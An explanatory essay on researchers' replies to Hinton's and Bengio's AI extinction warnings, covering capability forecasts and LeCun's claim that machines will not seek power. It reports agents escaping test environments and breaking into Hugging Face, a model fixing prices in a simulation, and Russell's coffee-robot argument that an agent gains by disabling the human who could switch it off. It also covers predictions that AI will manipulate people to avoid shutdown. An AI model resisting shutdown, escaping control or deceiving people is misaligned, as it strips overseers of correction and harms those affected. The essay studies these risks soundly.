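# Machine-learning researchers' replies to Hinton's and Bengio's extinction warnings

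## What Hinton and Bengio warned of, and the three kinds of reply

In the spring of 2023, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the computer scientists whose research made today's artificial intelligence (AI) possible, began to warn publicly that AI could cause human extinction. Their warnings divided researchers in machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Several of the field's best-known researchers replied that the danger was not real. Others objected that some people stood to gain from the fear, or that it drew attention away from other problems. The dispute has continued for more than three years, during which AI systems have become far more capable.

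### The warnings of 2023

The first appeal was the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on dangers from powerful technologies. The signatories, eventually more than 31,000, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's newest language model (a program that learns to produce text by predicting it). If the laboratories would not stop by themselves, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Bengio signed on 29 March, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), a notice from Mila, the Montreal institute he founded.

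The letter warned of propaganda and lost jobs as well as extinction, with "nonhuman minds" that might outnumber and replace people. Its first footnote cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. The linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote that paper, soon became prominent critics of the extinction warnings.

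Hinton spoke out at the beginning of May, when he left Google. According to the headline of CBS News' *"Godfather of artificial intelligence" leaves Google* (2023), he left to talk about AI's potential dangers. Some of his friends thought this was a mistake. Aaron Brindle, who had long handled his press relations at Google, gently advised him that speaking out might overshadow his other achievements. Hinton told Toronto Life, in *Rage Against the Machine*, that he did not much care about his legacy, and that the best thing to do with a good reputation is to "squander it".

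The most famous of the warnings followed on 30 May. It was a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the notable signatories. They include Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI, also signed, as did specialists in pandemics, climate and nuclear weapons. The leaders of Meta, the owner of Facebook, had not signed.

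Signing the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* committed nobody to a probability, a date or a policy, as the organisers intended. They explain in the preamble that experts found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a short text would let each of them see how many others shared that concern. The brevity helped to make the list of signatories long and varied. The first names included the men who were building the most powerful AI systems, and the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked the day it was released whether the statement was a marketing ploy.

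### Two routes to catastrophe

As Axios explained in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), researchers who fear a catastrophe generally worry that people will either turn very powerful AI into a weapon or lose control of it.

Misuse is the simpler route. The user wants to do harm, and the system does what the user asks, without needing any aims of its own. Hinton's examples include dangerous biological viruses and devastating cyberattacks. Few people have the skills for either, and a system that supplies those skills increases the number who could try.

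Loss of control needs no malicious user, but more has to go wrong for it to happen. It begins with misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. In July 2026, for example, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that act on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Bengio told the Canadian broadcaster CTV that that summer's events showed developers were building "AIs that have their own goals", as Yeni Şafak reported in *Canadian AI pioneer warns of human extinction threat* (2026). He also described a less dramatic form of the problem, in which a system pursues exactly the goal people gave it and causes harm in the process.

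A weak misaligned system is a nuisance that its owner can switch off. The worry about stronger ones rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that capable agents with very different final goals will have the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. A system that designs bridges and one that trades shares will each do better with more computers and worse if somebody shuts it down. Hinton described the idea to Rothman (2023) in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*: "There's a very general subgoal that helps with almost all goals: get more control". The argument assumes only that people stand between the system and something useful to it, not that the system hates them.

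Whether people could then stop the system depends on how capable it is. Superintelligence is an AI system that exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not superintelligent, because it would also have to outdo the best programmers, lawyers and military planners. Hinton doubts that putting a person in charge of an off switch would be a reliable safeguard. In October 2023 he predicted that AI would learn to manipulate people so that they would not switch it off, as Hogg (2023) reported in *Rogue AI will learn to 'manipulate people'*. On this view, a system could do enormous damage through conversation alone, without a body or weapons.

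The worst outcomes on either route fall under existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's control over its future. Examples are an engineered pandemic that left no survivors and a world in which people lived on but could never again overrule the machines that ran it. Disasters that people could recover from do not count. One example is a shutdown of a banking system, which Bengio said would be "very, very serious" in an interview with the news agency AFP that The Straits Times carried as *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology* (2026).

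### Why the warnings carried weight in the field

Hinton, Bengio and the French computer scientist Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on deep neural networks. These are programs made of many layers of simple connected units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections until the program's output fits the training examples. Today's leading AI systems are deep neural networks. In 2023 Hinton and Bengio were the two most cited computer scientists in the world. By November 2026 Bengio was the most cited living scientist in any discipline, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026). Hinton also received the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for foundational work on neural networks. Because the two had worked out much of how these systems work, other machine-learning researchers could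 not dismiss their warnings as ignorance of the technology, as they could a philosopher's.

Both had also changed their minds, and both gave reasons. In the University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation*, Hinton explains that he came to think the digital intelligence behind programs such as ChatGPT might have an unexpected advantage over biological intelligence. He argues that identical copies of one network can run on many computers, learn from different data, and pool what they learn by combining the changes to their connections, whereas people can share what they know only slowly, by talking and teaching.

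Bengio's account is mostly about speed. He told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that he and other leading researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away. Recent progress had led them to believe it could arrive within years or a few decades.

Hinton and Bengio became worried because they had revised their judgement of how well machines learn and how soon they might overtake people, not because they had discovered a new way for AI to go wrong. Colleagues who judged those things differently had no need to share their worry. LeCun did not share it, and he had won the Turing Award with them for the same body of work, so the disagreement could not be settled by comparing credentials.

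### Where the two stand in autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and said that AI could "kill us all" by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was right and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligent systems. NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) reports that Victoria Derbyshire, presenting the BBC programme Newsnight, later asked Hinton whether he put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%.

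Hinton answered, "A 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate to me", according to the fuller transcript that NDTV printed in *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* (2026). He added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate, and that it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%. Both the 10% and the ten years came from Derbyshire's question, and Hinton accepted the figure as reasonable without deriving it or claiming to have done so.

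Hinton's estimate of the time available has changed more than his estimate of the risk. In July 2025 he put the chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years at 20%, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). His usual figure for extinction in the coming decades was 10% to 20%, which is close, though it measures a slightly different risk. But on Newsnight he said that he had once thought in terms of 30 to 50 years, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or fewer, as Infobae reported in *Quizá en 10 años o menos* (2026).

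Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that Hinton's figure was "not grounded on science" and that all his predictions had been wrong. In *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, Constantin (2026) reports Hinton's reply that he was pointing to a serious risk, not making a specific forecast, and that nobody would board a bus after hearing it had a 10% chance of crashing. The analogy gives a good reason to act on a 10% risk but doesn't show that the risk is 10%. Huang and Hinton are closer on that point than they sound, since Hinton says that no one has a method for measuring the risk.

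On 13 October Hinton and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in an open letter with a narrower aim than the pause proposed in 2023. The signatories want an international organisation to set rules for containing AI models capable of hacking and to keep a register of escapes. Hinton's larger hope is that developers will build AI that cares about people as a mother cares about her child, although IBTimes UK noted in *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) that researchers have no reliable way to do this. In November he told Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, that there was "a significant chance" of AI exterminating humanity and that much could still be done to prevent it. He rejects the label "doomer" and thinks AI could bring a wonderful future, but he has also said that humanity might have been better off without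 it, according to Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton* (2026).

Bengio told AFP in September that humanity was "losing control" of AI, and he compared governing it to controlling nuclear weapons through treaties and international institutions. He names the destruction of humanity as one extreme among the possible outcomes. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build advanced AI that people can trust. The governments of Canada and Germany have since awarded it 300 million Canadian dollars.

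### The critics, and what each reply would prove

LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist in 2023, argues that existing systems are far from being capable enough to be dangerous and that an intelligent machine would not necessarily seek power. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, also doubts that such capability is close. Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain, argues that fear of extinction helps large companies get regulation that hurts their competitors. Gebru, Bender and other AI ethics researchers object that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harms AI does to people now, such as discrimination and exploited labour.

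LeCun and Mitchell say the warnings are false, Ng says they serve an interest, and the ethics researchers say they set the wrong priority. Only the first reply, if correct, would mean that the risk is small.

A warning can be true even if the person giving it profits from it. But that profit is a reason to trust the warning less if readers cannot check the facts for themselves, and most people who read the 2023 statement could not. The reason is stronger for a chief executive than for Hinton, who had just left his job at Google in order to speak. It also applies to people who play down the danger. Hinton made this point about Huang, who "wants to sell more chips" and so has a large financial interest in AI not slowing down, as NDTV reported in *You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet* (2026).

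An argument about priorities can succeed even if the extinction risk is real, because present harms are certain and people may know better how to reduce them. But its strength still depends on the size of the risk. With more than eight billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction means over 800 million expected deaths, and few people who accepted that estimate would call extinction a side issue. A critic who wants to rank extinction low must therefore argue that the estimate is much too high or that the proposed work would do little to reduce the risk.

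A reply that the warnings are false has to address both loss of control and deliberate misuse. If machines will never seek power, there is much less reason to fear losing control to them, but a terrorist with an AI-designed virus is as dangerous as before. The claim that AI is far from having dangerous abilities addresses both risks, since a system too weak to do great harm can't do it whether it acts on its own or someone misuses it. That claim is also the most likely to become outdated, because LeCun and Mitchell made it about the systems of 2023, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

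## LeCun's and Mitchell's claim that AI is far from dangerous ability

Two weeks after the one-sentence statement on extinction, LeCun said at a press event in Paris that the idea of AI as a grave threat to humanity was "preposterously ridiculous". He said there was "no question" that machines would eventually outsmart people, but not for many years, as Taylor (2023) reported in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*. He told the BBC that it would take years if not decades, according to Mogg in *AI ‘godfather’ says fears of existential threat are overblown*. In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal asked him whether AI would soon be powerful enough to threaten humanity, and he called the idea "complete B.S." He told the paper that a cat has a mental model of the physical world, lasting memory, and some ability to reason and plan, all of which, in his view, the best language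 models lacked.

His argument has four steps:

1. Language models lack a model of the physical world, lasting memory, reasoning and planning.
2. Larger models and more training text will not supply what is missing.
3. Human-level AI therefore needs new designs, and is far off.
4. Warnings of extinction are therefore premature.

Mitchell's doubts are older and more general. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she described how AI researchers since the 1950s had repeatedly made confident forecasts and been disappointed. She blamed mistaken assumptions about intelligence. One is that success at a narrow task is a first step towards general intelligence. She cited the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who likened this to praising the first monkey to climb a tree for its progress towards the moon. Another is that whatever is hard for people is also hard for machines, but computers mastered chess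 long before they could match a toddler at getting around a room.

In 2023 Mitchell expected AI to remain below human level for a long time, and she did not accept that superhuman AI was certain to come. If she is right, there may be nothing to guard against for generations. LeCun thought superhuman AI was certain and only its date was in doubt, so he needs another reason to be calm about what happens when it arrives.

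### Why LeCun distrusts next-word prediction

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each time picking a likely continuation of everything so far, including its own earlier output. LeCun thinks this method is bound to go wrong in long answers. If every token has a small probability *e* of taking the answer off course, and the model can never get back, the probability that an answer of *n* tokens is still correct is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With *e* at 1%, an answer of 100 tokens is correct 37% of the time, and one of 1,000 tokens about once in 23,000 attempts. Better training lowers *e*, but the probability of a correct answer still falls as the answer gets longer.

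The algebra is correct, but it rests on two doubtful assumptions, that each token's risk of error is independent of the others and that every mistake is final. A person who writes a wrong line in a calculation often notices a contradiction later and goes back. Developers can train a language model to do the same, and since 2024 they have done so on a large scale, using problems whose answers a computer can check.

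LeCun also argues that text is too limited a source of knowledge. Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người* reports his comparison between a large model and a four-year-old. A typical large model trains on about 20 trillion tokens, roughly 60 terabytes of text. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, during which the eyes have sent the brain around 100 terabytes, at some two megabytes per second. So the child has taken in at least as much data as the model, nearly all of it about how physical things behave. A person reading twelve hours a day would need 400,000 years to read a comparable amount of text, 30 trillion tokens, according to an estimate in Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun*.

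This comparison counts bytes, which are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Successive moments of vision are almost identical, whereas a physics textbook condenses centuries of observation. Children born blind also grow up to reason and plan. LeCun's figures are good evidence that children learn differently from language models, but much weaker evidence that a system trained mainly on text cannot become very capable.

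LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which he presented to students at Sciences Po in Paris in September 2026, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). A program that tries to predict the next frame of a video pixel by pixel devotes much of its computation to details that nobody could predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will flutter. In a JEPA system, one network turns the scene into a compact internal description, and another predicts the description of what comes next. Because training compares descriptions instead of pixels, the system can ignore the leaves and track an approaching car.

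The result is what LeCun calls a world model. If the system also takes a proposed action as an input, it can predict the outcomes of several actions and choose the action that best meets its objective. This would provide the planning that he says language models lack. In 2025 he and colleagues at Meta trained such a model, V-JEPA 2, mostly on internet video. They got promising results using it for the simple task of making robot arms pick up and move objects in laboratories that were not in its training data.

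LeCun has since left Meta to build world models at his own company, AMI Labs, and he regards language models as a dead end, as Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. His work there is in tension with his reassurance that human-level AI is far off, because it will arrive sooner if JEPA is the missing design and AMI Labs succeeds.

### What language models went on to do

In January 2022, LeCun predicted to the podcaster Lex Fridman that no language model, however large, would learn from text alone that an object resting on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. He thought this was too obvious for anyone to have written down. By 2023, OpenAI's models were answering such questions correctly.

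Better evidence about long tasks comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Its staff time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then find the length of task that a model completes half the time, which they call the model's time horizon. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

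METR's time horizon estimates are rough. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) warned against taking them literally, although she works at METR. Few of the tasks are very long, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a range of 5.3 to 66. The trend is more certain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error in those times could more than double the horizons or cut them by more than half, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10%.

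Figures from inside OpenAI allow a rough check on the idea that errors accumulate. If a model made mistakes at a constant rate and never recovered from one, doubling a task's length would square the probability of success. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents had a 46% success rate in October on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Squaring that gives 21% for tasks twice as long, but the agents managed 35%. In March, their success rate on the shorter tasks was 23%, which implies 5% on the longer ones, but they managed 13%.

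This test is imperfect because a mixture of very easy and nearly impossible tasks would also make success fall slowly as tasks get longer. But the agents' success on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months, which is hard to explain if their design makes sustained work impossible. LeCun's prediction that accumulating errors would rule out such work has failed.

The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of jobs. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 to measure how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent then succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2. The model still failed on more than half of the projects, which is well short of human level, but its score was more than sixteen times the best score thirteen months earlier.

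LeCun has said that a language model has a gigantic memory and can retrieve information but doesn't invent new solutions, according to Xataka. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, as the blogger thezvi recounts in *AI #196*. Claude could not have retrieved the proof, because nobody had found one before. Alpoge worked on it too, so the proof doesn't show what Claude could do alone, but it contradicts the claim that such systems invent nothing new.

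A month before that proof, LeCun had granted in Seoul that language models excel at programming and mathematics. He attributed this to the predictable sequences in those subjects, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). That might explain success at school algebra, but it is a poor explanation for solving a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 167 years. The research group Epoch AI gives a better explanation in *Have AI capabilities accelerated*. A computer can check answers in both subjects automatically, so developers can let a model attempt millions of problems and reinforce whatever worked.

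### Scale was not the only way forward

Many others shared LeCun's doubt that scale would be enough. In early 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, published a survey with 475 respondents. Some 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. They answered before nearly all the results described above.

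LeCun and Mitchell may still have been right. Besides building larger models and feeding them more text, developers trained models to reason step by step, let them compute for longer before answering, and gave them tools and files for keeping notes. The AI100 study, in which an international panel reviews the state of AI every five years, concluded in 2026 that scaling had driven the main advances but was running short of data and computing power. Developers had therefore moved towards reasoning, as Smith (2026) reported in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*.

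The argument from "scale is not enough" to "human-level AI is far off" assumes that whatever must be added to language models will take a long time to find. But some of what LeCun thought was missing came within about two years from additions to existing models, without a wholly new design. A researcher could therefore have agreed with the 76% and still expected rapid progress.

El Louadi (2025) was still confident in the sceptical case late that year. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, he called the models of the day "narrow, statistically trained artefacts" and found no sign that AI was speeding up its own development. He pointed out that annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, had shrunk from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose. But scores cannot exceed 100%, so gains must shrink as models approach that limit.

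METR later investigated Anthropic for 11 weeks and found that scores for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research and was confident that it did not come from faster growth in training compute, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* This contradicted El Louadi's broader claim that progress showed no acceleration, but his observation that no system improves itself without people still held, because human researchers remained in charge.

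Outsiders cannot fully check METR's judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

### What AI still does badly

LeCun's claims about the physical world have held up best. In Seoul he pointed out that no car could yet drive itself anywhere a person could, although a teenager learns to drive in hours, and that no robot could do a job without training for it. Mitchell's point that tasks easy for people can be hard for machines, and the reverse, has also held up well. AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis before any machine could drive as well as a teenager.

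Models also show weaknesses on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, too. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were nevertheless "borderline above the bar" on the design task, where models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

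Ordinary office work is harder for AI than benchmarks suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used figures from Google and OpenAI to work out the longest real task an agent could complete 80% of the time. The answer was about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, whereas projections from benchmark scores were 41 and 33 times as long. Naam's figures are more relevant than METR's to an employer who wants to hand over work without checking it.

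Reliability matters less to someone planning an attack. If an agent has a 5% chance of breaking into a computer network on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds is more than 99%. An AI system trying to take control from people might not get to try again, because one visible failure might lead its owners to shut it down. The unreliability that Naam describes is therefore more reassuring about loss of control than about misuse.

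Two of LeCun's predictions cannot yet be judged. At Davos in January 2025, he predicted that language models would remain the central part of AI systems for only three to five more years, a period that ends in 2028 at the earliest. He also says that scaling them will never produce human-level AI. Current models are far ahead of most people in some subjects and behind a child at some physical tasks, so they neither confirm nor refute that claim. Mitchell's "long time" also cannot be judged after only three years.

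### Slow institutions

The strongest sceptical position of late 2026 is compatible with AI being powerful. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI a transformative technology and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that people and organisations will set the pace at which it changes society. They give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery and produce many more candidates, but each drug must still go through years of clinical trials.

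They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. In their own experiment, leading agents carried out open-ended AI research and wrote papers on it, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. This result bears directly on the fear that AI will take over AI research and improve itself ever faster. Research includes choosing a worthwhile question, and no automatic check can show whether a model has chosen well. METR's results on designing tests support the existence of a gap, but they are weaker evidence that it is growing, given how much the newer models had improved in a year.

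Kapoor and colleagues are more persuasive about the economy than about catastrophe. A drug company needs a regulator's permission to sell what an AI system has discovered, but a person can release an engineered virus without anyone's permission, and an agent that has escaped from its developer's computers can act without it too. Kapoor and colleagues address such dangers by proposing to make society more resilient, with the alignment of AI systems as only one of several defences, and they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. Here they disagree with Hinton and Bengio about remedies, which gives no reason to think the two researchers' warnings premature.

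### Why "far off" does not mean safe

According to Mogg, Bengio agreed with LeCun in 2023 that the systems of the day were nowhere near posing an existential risk, but said that more advanced versions might be catastrophic and that there was "too much uncertainty" about where AI would be in a few years. Pointing out GPT-4's limitations therefore did not answer his warning. To call the warning premature, LeCun had to show that there would be enough time to make later systems safe and that people would use that time to do so.

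LeCun said in Paris that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. Engineers did eventually make turbojets extremely reliable. The analogy makes some sense because the details of a safe design depend on the machine. If future AI runs on world models, much of today's work on making language models safe may be of little use.

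But engineers made jet engines reliable partly by studying the ones that failed, and nobody could study an AI failure that had killed everyone. The jet-engine analogy has also weakened since 2023, because researchers can now test real capable agents instead of having to imagine them.

Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that in October 2026 LeCun still had "zero concerns" about the summer's incidents, in which AI agents had broken into outside computer systems. He said the agents at Hugging Face had done exactly what people asked of them and had got out because their developers had built leaky test environments. He may be right about the cause, but an agent that can escape a leaky test environment and break into another company's computers already has a dangerous ability, though one far short of what it would take to exterminate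 humanity. The claim that AI is far from dangerous is out of date, at least for hacking. If LeCun is to be confident about machines that will one day outsmart people, he needs a reason other than that they are far off, and his main one is his claim that intelligent machines will not seek power.

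## LeCun's claim that intelligent machines will not seek power

LeCun expects machines to become smarter than people one day, but he does not expect them to take over. He thinks the wish to dominate comes from evolution rather than intelligence, so machines will lack it. He also thinks engineers will design machines to be obedient, fix problems step by step, and use other AI systems to defend people in an emergency. If he is wrong about the wish to dominate, his argument depends entirely on these safeguards.

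### Intelligence without ambition

In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in September 2019, LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that AI systems had no need to develop a survival instinct because they did not go through natural selection. They treat intelligence as an ability to gain and apply knowledge in pursuit of a goal that has to come from somewhere else. In animals, the goal came from natural selection. Creatures that struggled to survive and breed left more offspring, so even the simplest have these drives as instincts. Among the ancestors of humans, intelligence also helped individuals win rank, which is why people find it natural to link intelligence with rank.

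LeCun and Zador cite other clever animals as evidence. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy. The males of both species do fight, but over females. LeCun and Zador conclude that the urge to dominate correlates with testosterone more than with intelligence, and add that the people who seek power are rarely the cleverest.

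LeCun's argument is a good answer to the *Terminator* films, in which a military computer becomes self-aware and starts a nuclear war, and to anyone who infers ambition from intelligence alone. But the same reasoning implies that intelligence does not supply good goals. One creature can also ruin another without wanting to dominate it. People have cleared large areas of the orangutans' forest to plant oil palms, though few of them wished orangutans any harm.

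Hinton's and Bengio's worry about loss of control rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that staying switched on and gaining resources help with almost any goal. On this view, a machine could seek both without wanting to dominate people. LeCun and Zador did not discuss that thesis in their article, and readers soon asked them about it.

### The coffee robot

LeCun posted the article on Facebook, where a commenter named Elliot Olds described an AI system with the goal of making as much money as possible on the stock market. Olds said it would resist being shut down, because that would stop it making money, and would seek power to make more. Bengio, Zador and the textbook author Stuart Russell joined the discussion. The post *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces what they wrote.

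Russell gave the example of a robot that fetches coffee, which he described as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions in sequence and collects rewards that depend on what happens. The robot is rewarded only for delivering the coffee. A human might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the human.

Suppose the coffee is worth one point and the human would otherwise switch the robot off with probability *p*. A robot that goes straight for the coffee earns 1 − *p* points on average. A robot that presses the button first earns the full point, so pressing is better whenever *p* is above zero. If *p* is 1%, pressing gains the robot only a hundredth of a point, but it has no reason not to press, so it does, even though nobody gave it hatred, ambition or a survival instinct.

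Zador questioned whether switching off the human was the best solution. He argued that in the real world, a robot that attacked people would risk retaliation, and one strong enough to ignore that risk would have other options, such as putting a force field around its off switch. He compared killing the human to answering "find two numbers that add up to 4" with 642 and −638. Russell replied that killing the human was the best solution in the model he had defined, and that he also wanted to avoid a robot nobody could switch off.

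Russell's model proves that a machine can have a reason to resist shutdown without any drive to survive. It does not show how often resistance will be worthwhile for real machines, which face trade-offs and have many options, and Zador was right to press him on that. But the force field is not reassuring, because people who can never switch off a powerful machine have lost control of it, whether or not it kills anyone.

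LeCun said he understood the argument but thought it mattered only in a fantasy world where people were clever enough to design superintelligent machines yet stupid enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He compared it to warning that cars without brakes would kill people.

His safeguard is easy to add to Russell's model. If the designers subtract *K* points for disabling the human, pressing the button earns the robot 1 − *K*, and the robot does better to leave the human alone whenever *K* is larger than *p*. A large enough penalty therefore solves the problem as Russell stated it. But the designers also have to think of other actions that lower *p*, such as locking the kitchen door or lying to the human about what the robot is doing, because the robot still gains from any that escape the penalty.

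LeCun also pointed out that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. That is true of errands, which end, but Olds's stock trader never finishes its work, and neither would an AI system that ran a company or guarded a network. LeCun accepted that open-ended objectives were dangerous in a superintelligent machine, and said that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to build them in without safeguards.

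By the end of the exchange, LeCun had conceded that designing good objectives is hard, that there would be mistakes, and that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives. He agreed that people must therefore be able to change a machine's objective, and must do so whenever bad effects appear. He still denied that there was a high risk of building an existential threat by accident. Such threats, he wrote, "have to be explicitly designed as such", and he argued that instrumental goals are much weaker drives than built-in ones. Russell offered climate change as a counterexample. He argued that nobody designed fossil-fuel companies to endanger humanity, but they did so by pursuing profit, as people had set them up to do.

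LeCun thought the remaining disagreement was about the risk of inadvertently building a powerful system with a bad objective that people "somehow" could not modify. Instrumental convergence is one way this could happen. A machine built to make money will make less of it if somebody gives it a different goal, so it has a reason to stop people from changing its goal, as well as from switching it off. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) lists preserving one's goals among the standard instrumental goals, beside self-preservation and gaining resources. LeCun replied to such worries that engineers can physically alter a machine's firmware (the software built into it), which nobody can do to a person, but this works only if the machine is unable to prevent it.

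### Knowing what people value

Mitchell is confident for a different reason. According to Swoboda and colleagues, she told El País in April 2024 that she did not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, such as the wrongness of killing everybody. Her view is hard to reconcile with LeCun's, because if intelligence is only a means to whatever goal a system has, becoming superintelligent will not make the system care about them.

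Language models offer some support for her view. Russell's robot is dangerous because it considers only the coffee, whereas a language model has learned from an enormous amount of writing about what people want and what they think is wrong. Someone who asks it to plan an errand does not have to tell it to avoid killing anyone. The old fear that a machine would grant a wish too literally, as in the story of King Midas, is therefore less pressing than it was.

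Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues against Mitchell in the blog post *Munk AI debate* that a system can understand a value without acting on it. He divides common sense into knowledge of how things are, such as that mice are smaller than elephants, and knowledge of how people ought to behave. An intelligent sociopath has both kinds of knowledge but isn't motivated by the second. Byrnes expects the same of AI unless researchers make a specific effort to prevent it and find new technical ideas for doing so.

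Anthropic reports that its model Claude Fable 5 fixed prices during a simulated business test and rationalised doing so, although it had earlier described the practice as unethical. The episode shows that a correct answer to a question about ethics is poor evidence of what a system will do, though one case doesn't establish that models usually ignore the values they can describe.

In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), Bengio noted that bargains between people or countries last only when neither side can be confident of defeating the other. A superintelligent system might well be confident of defeating humanity, so people could not count on a bargain with it. He also thinks a machine could acquire a drive to survive simply because somebody gave it one, and he believes a small minority of people would welcome AI overlords. LeCun's argument from evolution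 does not address this possibility, since it concerns only the drives that machines would have if nobody put them there. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*, reported that by May 2026 Bengio was warning of machines with their own "preservation goals".

### Building in obedience

Objective-driven AI is LeCun's proposed design for safe machines, in which a system plans actions to meet a set objective within built-in constraints. The system uses a world model to predict the outcome of each possible plan. It scores each outcome on how well the plan does the task and whether it breaks a constraint, for example by swinging a knife near a person. It carries out the plan with the best total score, so it should reject harmful plans before acting. In the 2019 exchange, LeCun added that part of the objective should be trainable, so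 that the machine's handlers could teach it good behaviour much as parents teach children.

This design would have an advantage over language models, which learn their behaviour in training and have no separate list of constraints for an engineer to read or edit. Bengio agreed in 2019 that people have far more control over machines than over one another, because they can design and train a machine's objective.

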